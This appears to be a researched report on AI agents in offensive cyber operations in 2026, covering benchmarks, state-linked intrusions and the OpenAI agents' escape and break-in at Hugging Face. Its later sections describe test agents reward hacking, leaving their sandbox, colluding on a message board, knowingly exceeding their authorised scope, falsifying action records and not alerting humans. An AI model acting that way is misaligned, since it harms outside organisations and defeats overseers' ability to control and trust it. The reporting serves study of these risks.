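Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are only a rough guide. The scores of zero at the top level are more informative. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed did not extend to fully hardened targets.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find new flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This sounds more alarming than Irregular's finding but is compatible with it, because "many well-protected systems" need not include the best-protected ones. The rating also concerns breaking individual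 systems, and an intruder who has broken one still has to get through the rest of the network unnoticed.

Cheating is another reason for caution about all these scores. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Much of this is what researchers call reward hacking, getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. Some of these shortcuts might work just as well for an attacker in a real network, but those that depend on how the test was built would not, and they make the agent look more capable than it is. Some benchmarks check for this. ExploitGym has an AI judge confirm that the agent used the flaw it was given, though in Anthropic's results the judge was the same model that was being tested.

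The scores are fairly strong evidence that the best agents can take over a small, weakly defended network once they have a foothold. The evidence is weaker for networks with basic protection, where agents have come within a step of the goal. The scores do not show that an agent could get through a large organisation's network while a competent security team was looking for it.

### The simulated industrial plant

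AISI's "Cooling Tower" range represents a plant with an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to the blog monkfrom.earth. The early version of Mythos Preview could not finish the range in April 2026. AISI noted that it got stuck in the office IT part, so the failure was little evidence of how well it could attack operational technology (OT). The later version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish it.

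No other model had managed it by July. Opus 5, which did at least as well on the company network, captured three of the plant's five flags in its best attempts. On average, it got further than Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview. AISI drew no strong conclusion about what Opus 5 could do to real operational technology.

Three completed runs by one model show that an AI agent can sometimes go from an office network to simulated industrial equipment and disrupt it without human help. These runs are weak evidence about any particular power station or waterworks. The designers of a test range know that an intruder can reach its goal, and the range has no staff to close breakers by hand or reload controllers from backups, as people did in Ukraine and Poland.

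## What happened when attackers handed intrusions to AI agents?

AI agents have done most of the hands-on work in several real intrusions since 2025, and Google believes they ran one operation unsupervised from start to finish. People still built or assembled the tools and, in the cases published in enough detail to tell, chose the first targets. Agents have given state-linked groups more labour and speed, mostly for methods they already used. The evidence is uneven, because each case rests largely on one company's account and some totals come from the agents' own records.

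### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that attackers were using its AI coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after the discovery, the company banned the accounts it identified and alerted the authorities and affected organisations. It did not name the victims or say when the campaign had begun.

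The group had built software that split each attack into small jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude. As in the 2026 attack on Taiwan, the attackers misled the model about their purpose. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, tried stolen credentials on one system after another, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Most of its tools were ordinary open-source security programs. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

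Human operators made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and decided what data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic reconstructed, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The 80 to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the work, but the operators still controlled the attack because they could stop it at each important point.

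Claude also made things up. It often overstated its findings, reported credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors may be one reason the attackers broke into only a handful of their 30 targets, though human teams often fail too.

Outside researchers doubted the evidence more than the general idea. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticized Anthropic for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders use to look for the same intruder. Other researchers pointed out how much human work the "autonomous" campaign still needed, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

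Anthropic bases its case for autonomy on the pace of the work. At its peak, the operation made several requests per second, which no person could do by hand. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader. This is good evidence of automation, but an ordinary script can also send several requests per second, so the claim that the model made the tactical choices depends on records that Anthropic holds.

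The pace of the work does not show who was behind it. Anthropic published no evidence for its attribution to the Chinese state, and its later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the campaign only as "suspected state-sponsored". That report lists indicators of compromise, which critics had said were missing, for several newer groups but not for GTG-1002. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject because it recommends AI to defenders. But a company gains little by inventing a story in which its own product breaks into government agencies and misreports the results.

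### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google published the next case on 8 September 2026, in a report on activity from April to June. Its subsidiary Mandiant had investigated a break-in at an organisation's cloud systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that, after breaking in, the intruder used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to assemble a team of agents, which scanned for other victims and collected their credentials. The agents dealt with technical problems without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

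The agents compromised thousands of third-party credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Google suspected a financial motive but did not publicly name a group. A stolen credential only gives an attacker access, so the count does not show how much damage followed. Still, six hours gives defenders very little time to notice the theft, identify the affected accounts and change the passwords before anybody uses them. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expected criminals to favour "attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

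### Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had attacked an Asian government. Dream would not name the government, but the *Financial Times* identified it as Taiwan's. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) dates the campaign to 1–4 July. Dream had come across the operators' working files, an online archive of nearly 1,400 documents, which showed in unusual detail what the agents had done.

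The operators had combined two freely available agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes 12 waves of attack with up to eight agents working in parallel, each on its own target or technique. Starting from one government web portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, broke into 85 user accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. When an approach failed, they looked for another in published security research. Tenable found nothing new in the methods, which relied on weak passwords and badly configured systems.

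According to Dream, quoted by CyberScoop, the agents then scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies, government suppliers and a government email system for weaknesses. Some news stories say the attack "extended" to these organisations, but scanning alone does not give an attacker control of a power station.

The totals need some caution because, as Vectra AI's *Five AI attacks, the same three blind spots* notes, they come from reports the attackers' own software wrote, although Dream checked one of the figures itself. GTG-1002's operators had learned not to trust such reports without checking them. *Five AI attacks* also reports that a Dream spokesperson told the trade publication CSO Online that the research had found no evidence of a confirmed breach of the entity's systems. That is hard to reconcile with Dream's own post, which described "confirmed, real-world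 compromises".

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July, and said that the agencies had dealt with the attacks. The ministry gave no count of accounts or records in its statement, as reported in Blanchard and Satter's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) and Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The evidence is therefore solid that the attacks took place and that agents carried out part of them, but weaker on how much was taken.

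The attribution to China is plausible but unproven. The operators' internal notes were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in the traditional script used in Taiwan. The targets also matched known Chinese intelligence interests. But the ministry did not name China, and Tenable noted that the technical and linguistic evidence all came from Dream. Tenable thought the most likely culprit was a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker, with the state itself almost as likely. It also considered a false flag.

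Sources also disagreed about how autonomous the attack was. Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* quotes an expert who believed it was the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. Dream called it "near-autonomous" and said such a system takes careful human tuning. The ministry described a hybrid of manual work and AI agents. Kevin Surace, a security executive quoted in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, said people had still chosen the targets, defined the objectives and assembled the framework.

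Another case from the same summer suggests that the manual part can matter a lot. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found the exposed workspace of a Chinese-speaking individual who was using Hermes, one of the two programs behind the Taiwan attack. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that this person's autonomous attacks failed because they could not get past log-in controls, while the manual attacks worked. According to Tenable, the manual attacks took data from three systems and ran commands on 11 others. The agents and the human attacked different kinds of software, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the case shows that one freely available program can produce very different results depending on the target and on who sets it up.

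### CyberStrikeAI in Japan

In October 2026, an unidentified operator used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source security testing tool, against organisations in Japan. Researchers at TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, found the server the operator had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how the tool divided the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to a written report on each target, among 44 agents.

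The platform checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses it could exploit, at least 16 of them in Japan, in what TrendAI called a short period. The same operator had also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. TrendAI could not tell which AI models the platform had used. The published account mentions no confirmed theft from the 19 organisations, so the case is stronger evidence that an automated system can test many targets than that it can steal from them.

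TrendAI examined two other servers, each used by a different attacker against Japan. In one case, a person led a 24-day campaign in August and September, using an AI model to help plan it and write tools. That attacker stole land and business records, credentials and email data from a mapping server that still had its default password. In the other, an experienced operator used AI only to write tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October. This was the least automated operation and the longest-running. TrendAI concluded that AI had increased how much work attackers could do, but that the work still consisted of looking for systems left unsecured.

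### The unattended system that Google found

On 16 November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that waits for software makers to publish security fixes, works out what flaw each fix repairs, and attacks systems that have not yet installed it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto does not say how many sites the system broke into or how long the campaign lasted.

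Google called the hackers Russian-speaking because the code contained comments in Russian, but it did not name a group or state. The comments are thin evidence, since they show at most what language a programmer used. The French targets don't clearly point to espionage. The system also included a script that removed rival attackers' back doors, which would suit a criminal who wants sole use of a hacked site.

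Automatically generated attacks do not always work. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work, and Google thought AI had probably written them. However, a system that tests its own attempts can easily discard the failures, so it could still do harm even with a low success rate.

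Google also has a commercial interest in its findings, which it announced in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) while promoting its own AI defence product. The research contains clearer signs of state interest than the French case. Google saw open-source agent tools used in activity against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia, and found a China-linked group building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

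### State-linked cases in Anthropic's 2026 report

The most detailed account of a state-linked group using AI agents concerns GTG-20006, which Anthropic disrupted sometime between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds intrusion. One operator spoke Russian, and the group's methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. This attribution is better supported than those in the Taiwan and French cases, but Anthropic did not name an agency.

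GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. The results were substantial:

- the complete contents of mailboxes at two or more makers of drone components
- a full software development kit for a drone's vision system, which the group then spent several days taking apart
- mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute
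- more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa

The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets and running phishing campaigns to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Agents also monitored whether security products had started detecting the group's malware, and rebuilt it when they had. But a person made each targeting decision and directed the agents as they carried out the intrusions.

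A second group, GTG-10007, is harder to classify. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. At least two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations, took student data from an education company, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also had 13 unattended agents that gathered public military and government documents on a schedule.

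Anthropic called this espionage and thought the material matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it named no state sponsor. The students may have worked for a contractor, hoped to impress one, or sold what they found. Companies were behind earlier Chinese campaigns, so it is credible, though not proven, that the students worked for a contractor.

Most of the damage in these two cases came from operations that people steered closely. Anthropic likewise notes that, across its whole report, several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step. Autonomy made attacks cheaper and more numerous but did not determine how harmful each one was.

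### Which was the first autonomous attack?

At least three of these cases have been called the first of their kind. Anthropic described GTG-1002 as the first documented attack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. In August 2026, the technology news site Tom's Hardware called the Taiwan operation the first, and three months later Google said the same of the unattended system. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because "autonomous" can refer to several different jobs, which the table separates.

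| Case | Who chose the target? | Who built the tools? | Who approved each step? | Who used the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | People | People, mostly from open-source programs | People, at a few important points | People, and probably other teams who took over the access |
| Six-hour credential theft, 2026 | Not reported; agents scanned for victims | The attacker, from a coding chatbot and written instructions | Apparently nobody for much of the work | Not reported |
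| Taiwan, July 2026 | People chose the government; agents picked further systems | People, from two open-source programs | Nobody for most steps, according to Dream | Not reported |
| GTG-20006, 2025–26 | A person, each time | People and AI together | A person directed the intrusions; some scheduled jobs ran alone | People, who studied the data and chose new targets |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan, October 2026 | Not reported | Developers of a public tool, which the operator adopted | Largely automated | Not reported |
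| Google's unattended system, 2026 | Not reported | People | Nobody, according to Google | Not reported |

The cases differ most in who approved each step. GTG-1002's operators had to give approval before Claude exploited a flaw or used a stolen credential. In the Taiwan operation, the agents apparently went ahead without approval, and Google found no human involvement in the system that targeted French websites. If "autonomous" means that nobody approves the steps, that system fits the definition best, with the Taiwan operation close behind.

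GTG-1002 had already used AI agents to break into government agencies before the Taiwan operation. At most, the Taiwan operation was the first such attack without regular human approval, and the ministry's use of the word "hybrid" gives some reason to doubt even that.

As far as is known, every attack in the table served a human purpose. Cris Thomas, a security researcher Blanchard and Satter interviewed about Taiwan, said that somebody had to choose whom to attack and give the system an objective. These are all directed agents, unlike the ones that broke into Hugging Face without anyone's orders. Since 2025, operators have been able to leave more of the work to the agents after giving the first instruction.

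### What states gained

The clearest gain for attackers is saved labour. Charming Kitten's leaked timesheets show that Iranian intelligence has had to ration its operators' hours, and a state could use agents to cover many more targets with the same staff. GTG-1002's operators could supervise several intrusions for a few minutes each. Using AI to sort stolen data may matter as much as using it to break in. An intelligence service that copies hundreds of gigabytes of foreign email needs people who can read it, and GTG-20006 gave much of that work to AI.

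Agents have also made it easier for states to respond when defenders detect their malware. A group used to need time and programmers to replace malware that a security company had learned to recognise. GTG-20006's agents began replacing theirs as soon as they noticed it had been detected. Anthropic thought this could, at least in theory, let capable attackers adapt faster than defenders can issue new detections.

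Attackers without state backing have made these gains too. In Anthropic's report, one French-speaking activist using stolen access to AI models got into at least 14 of 42 targets, mainly political parties, media organisations and their suppliers. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters took log-in tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) summarises the conclusion that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage. That slightly overstates the case, since a state can still offer protection from arrest, years of salary and analysts who know what to do with a drone's software. But investigators can no longer assume that a skilled operation belongs to a state, which may help states deny involvement.

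Full automation is still unusual among the attackers whom AI companies can see. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic analyzed for misusing Claude, 67.3% used it to write malware and only 6.5% for lateral movement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Google's September report shows a similar pattern among state-linked groups. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a Chinese group used AI to profile targets and write malware, and an Iranian group used it for research, translation and deceptive messages, but a second Chinese group had built an automated pipeline for breaking in.

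These companies see only the attackers who use their models. Google suspects that a Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, broke into cloud systems and ran an open-weight model there, where no AI company could watch it. The most careful state groups are the most likely to take such precautions, so they probably use agents more than the published cases show.

None of these accounts includes confirmed interference with operational technology. The closest case is a boast by the criminals linked to ShinyHunters, who told an energy company that they could control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes. Attackers scanned the Taiwanese energy companies, and GTG-20006 sought designs and correspondence. So far, agents have helped states mainly with espionage, which requires reading and copying large amounts of material. There is no public sign that they have helped with the specialised knowledge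 that sabotage requires.

### Speed against stealth

According to Otto, Google found that the new attack tools trade stealth for speed and leave obvious traces even when they succeed. This looks like the opposite of how an APT works. Volt Typhoon kept some of its footholds for at least five years by doing very little, while the Taiwan agents ran 12 waves of attacks in four days and tried many passwords.

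Tenable's comparison of three agent operations supports Google's finding. The agents did not live off the land as Volt Typhoon did, and their rapid scanning and password-guessing should look abnormal to anyone watching. Evasion was also GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill in Irregular's laboratory tests.

Noise is a disadvantage only if defenders react in time, so a fast intruder who wants to copy a database and leave doesn't need to hide. Taiwan's national cybersecurity institute began issuing alerts on 20 July. If Tenable's dates are right, the agents had finished 16 days earlier. The median dwell time across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, long enough for the Taiwan campaign to run three times. In another case that Tenable cites, an agent diagnosed a failed action and tried a corrected version within 31 seconds.

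Pre-positioning, by contrast, requires access that lasts until a crisis that may be years away. An operation that sets off alarms on its first day may lose all its access when the victim investigates, and it also warns other potential victims. A group like Volt Typhoon would gain little from a fast but easily detected agent inside a water utility. It might gain more from agents that read stolen manuals on its own computers, where defenders wouldn't detect them.

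A state can also combine the two approaches. Anthropic saw evidence that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams for longer operations once the agents had collected what it wanted. GTG-20006 used AI itself to stay hidden, replacing malware that security products had recognised and automatically renewing its access to stolen accounts. The trade-off Google describes therefore seems to reflect how attackers have chosen to use agents so far, and what today's models do well, more than a fixed property of AI.

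These cases also overrepresent intrusions that were easy to detect. Dream, Unit 42 and TrendAI all worked from files that operators had left exposed, and Anthropic was monitoring its own model. A patient group that ran agents slowly on its own hardware and secured its files would be missing from this record, just as Volt Typhoon went undetected for its first few years.

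## What happened when AI agents broke into real systems without orders?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had ordered the attack. The agents were trying to pass the test, and many had tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models entered real systems during tests. Poor isolation made the best-documented break-ins possible, but it doesn't explain why the agents attempted them. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their task.

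### How OpenAI's agents got out

The test was ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent must produce a working exploit for a known software flaw. OpenAI was using it to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. The company had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

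Agents had been getting around that isolation since May. OpenAI's technical report describes a training run on 8 May in which an agent needed online files that it could not open. While looking for another way to get them, the agent found that it could leave a file on an internal service that supplied software to all the agents. Others began leaving notes for one another there, at first to ask whether anyone had a missing file. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time.

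On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents generated so much traffic that the service went down on 4 July. OpenAI then realised that the agents had taken it over. It rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents reached the internet again.

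### From exposed credentials to production servers

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, data or solutions related to their test. They went through most stages of an ordinary intrusion in less than a week.

| July 2026 (UTC) | Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | Escape | Agents set up a new message board and took over an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, to use as a base |
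| 10 | Stolen credentials | An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them with the others |
| 11, early morning | Initial access | A Hugging Face server disclosed confidential data, including some of the company's own credentials |
| 11, afternoon | First code on a server | An agent ran a command on a production server, one that runs the live service |
| 11–12 | Privilege escalation and lateral movement | Agents gained full control of at least one machine and high-level access to several clusters, or groups of linked machines |
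| 12–13 | Theft | Agents copied private data and source code |
| 13 | Eviction | Hugging Face cut off their access |

In all, the agents ran code on 41 production servers that process datasets. They got from the first of these servers to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Volt Typhoon spent nine months moving through a water utility's network, but it was trying to avoid detection, which the agents mostly were not.

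The agents downloaded four private code repositories and parts of several private datasets, including a 731-megabyte file from a similar hacking benchmark. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases, internal messaging and private network. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but the change never took effect.

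Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. That limited the harm, since a hidden change to a popular model could have spread to many organisations that download it, as the altered SolarWinds update did. Hugging Face is not a critical system in the way a power grid is, and the agents touched no operational technology. The intrusion is evidence of what undirected agents can do in a working company's network, where there are defenders and no one has planted a route to the goal.

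### How each company found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a combination of security alerts that its monitoring software had sorted using an AI model. To analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, the company first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

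OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. Two days later, an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking the company's own research systems. In one run that day, they gained control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two because its intruder had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail of the affair. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, eight days after the attack had ended. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, noted that OpenAI's employees did not know for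 several days what the models were doing.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals could have led it to respond earlier. The clearest was an alert on 27 June, which a person investigated, partly understood and judged not serious enough to stop the test. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the decision to let the evaluation run to the escapes of late May, but OpenAI's report dates that decision a month later.

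There may have been even earlier warnings. A *New York Times* investigation, quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, found that two employees had told executives months before the incident that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The newspaper had seen the employees' messages, which are better evidence than recollection alone.

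### One action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 of the intruders' actions, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. They averaged one action every 22 seconds for almost 108 hours. The agents spent about two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's systems and the rest preparing elsewhere.

The agents took 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, when they got into the servers, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The average interval between actions fell from 76 seconds to 11.

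A person could act every 22 seconds for an hour or two but not for four and a half days, and an ordinary script could act much faster. The pace seems to have come mainly from the number of agents. Roughly 700 took part in the attack, so the 17,600 actions average only about 25 per agent. The true number of actions was probably higher, because Hugging Face could count only those it recovered. The total also includes actions whether or not they succeeded, and OpenAI mentions a variety of failed attempts.

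### Why the agents wanted to cheat

AI companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, an automated grader usually scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader checks only what its designers thought to check. If an agent copies the answer and the grader can't tell, training rewards the copying. Training can therefore teach an agent reward hacking, the kind of cheating that AISI also found in its cyber tests.

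OpenAI describes an example from its training runs in which it asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent could test inputs on a hidden copy and compare the results, but it found a way to access the copy and submitted that as its own work. The grader gave it full marks. When OpenAI later reviewed the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, it found that such cheating had become more common as training went on, and that the agents had also increasingly probed the surrounding systems for tools they were not supposed to have.

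The July runs were tests, so a high score would have brought the agents no further reward. They seem to have carried over habits that had earned high scores in training.

Difficult tasks brought those habits out. Despite many attempts, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the test. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to join the board.

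Some of the 198 tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent was supposed to use did not give it enough control over the program. ExploitGym's designers estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible, which is higher than the 22% that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models have found the right answer to some impossible tasks by other means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as part of the explanation. An agent that judged its task impossible presumably had no accepted way to say so and stop.

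Hugging Face described the agents' whole intrusion as an attempt to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge", in a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The fullest study of the agents' reasoning found a slightly different motive.

### Inside the message board

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

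Agents on the board found a way to work out the correct answer to any task within hours. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they didn't just submit the answer. OpenAI was not running that check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents broke into a company because of this mistaken belief, when they could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

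Over the next few days, most of the agents' work on the board went into fooling this imagined scorer. Some agents tried to replace the program they had to attack with an easier one, and others tried to alter the records of their own actions. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. An AI classifier labeled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in learning about the scorer or getting access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30.

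Both motives are forms of reward hacking, so Hugging Face's explanation differs only slightly from the investigators', but the difference affects how we understand the agents' planning. An agent looking for clues about a scorer has no obvious stopping point, unlike one that wants an answer sheet and can stop once it finds it. Some agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help and joined in hoping to find something useful.

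The agents were also surprisingly cooperative. One handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it recruited went on to recruit others. Agents set up rules for pausing one another's work and later began signing important messages to prevent impersonation. Several agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results but might teach the others something. This is hard to explain if each agent was only pursuing its own score, although many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances and may have felt they had little to lose. OpenAI thinks that training agents to work in teams encouraged them to cooperate even where it had not given them permission.

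### Did the agents know it was wrong?

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and one noted that the user had authorised only "target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

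A few agents held back. One decided that the uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. An agent that had gained access to an email account proposed writing to a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, but dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. Some agents were evidently more willing to break into a server than to approach a person, unlike the agent in AISI's test, which invented identities to win over two software maintainers.

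Agents almost never considered telling a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six in which an agent thought about reporting what was going on, and none in which an agent reported it. One agent reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials.

The agents put much more effort into deceiving the scorer than into deceiving people. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain false records of what the agent had run. The ones that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors saw, unless the two reports refer to different logs. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people, such as a harmless-sounding description attached to malicious code. An agent's stated reasoning may not include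 everything that influences it, but these agents were open about cheating, so they are less likely to have been hiding a separate plan to deceive people.

### What the investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days without payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning. OpenAI chose the period they could study, which ended on 13 July, before the later attacks on its own systems. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how well it had responded. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty snippets of the agents' reasoning.

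The amount of material was a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The numbers of messages and participants come fairly directly from the records and are probably close to correct, but the figures for motives are much less certain.

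The investigators also admitted that they had thought about their relations with AI companies while drafting and editing, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They stood by their conclusions, but this possible influence still deserves some weight, especially since nobody independent has examined the questions that OpenAI excluded from the investigation.

Critics wanted OpenAI to disclose more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report contained almost none of the models' reasoning and nothing about what its employees had been thinking. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for the release of the models' complete activity traces, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). These would let others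 check the claims about motive, but they would also contain working attack methods and stolen credentials, so OpenAI could not safely publish them unedited.

### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September 2026. Its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and in one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

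*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, concluded that the mistake was only part of the explanation and that the models had also behaved badly. They had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

Meta's and Google's models also got into real companies during tests, and both developers confirmed the intrusions. CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. These cases show that the problem is not limited to one developer's training methods, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's assessments are more useful for working out why it happens.

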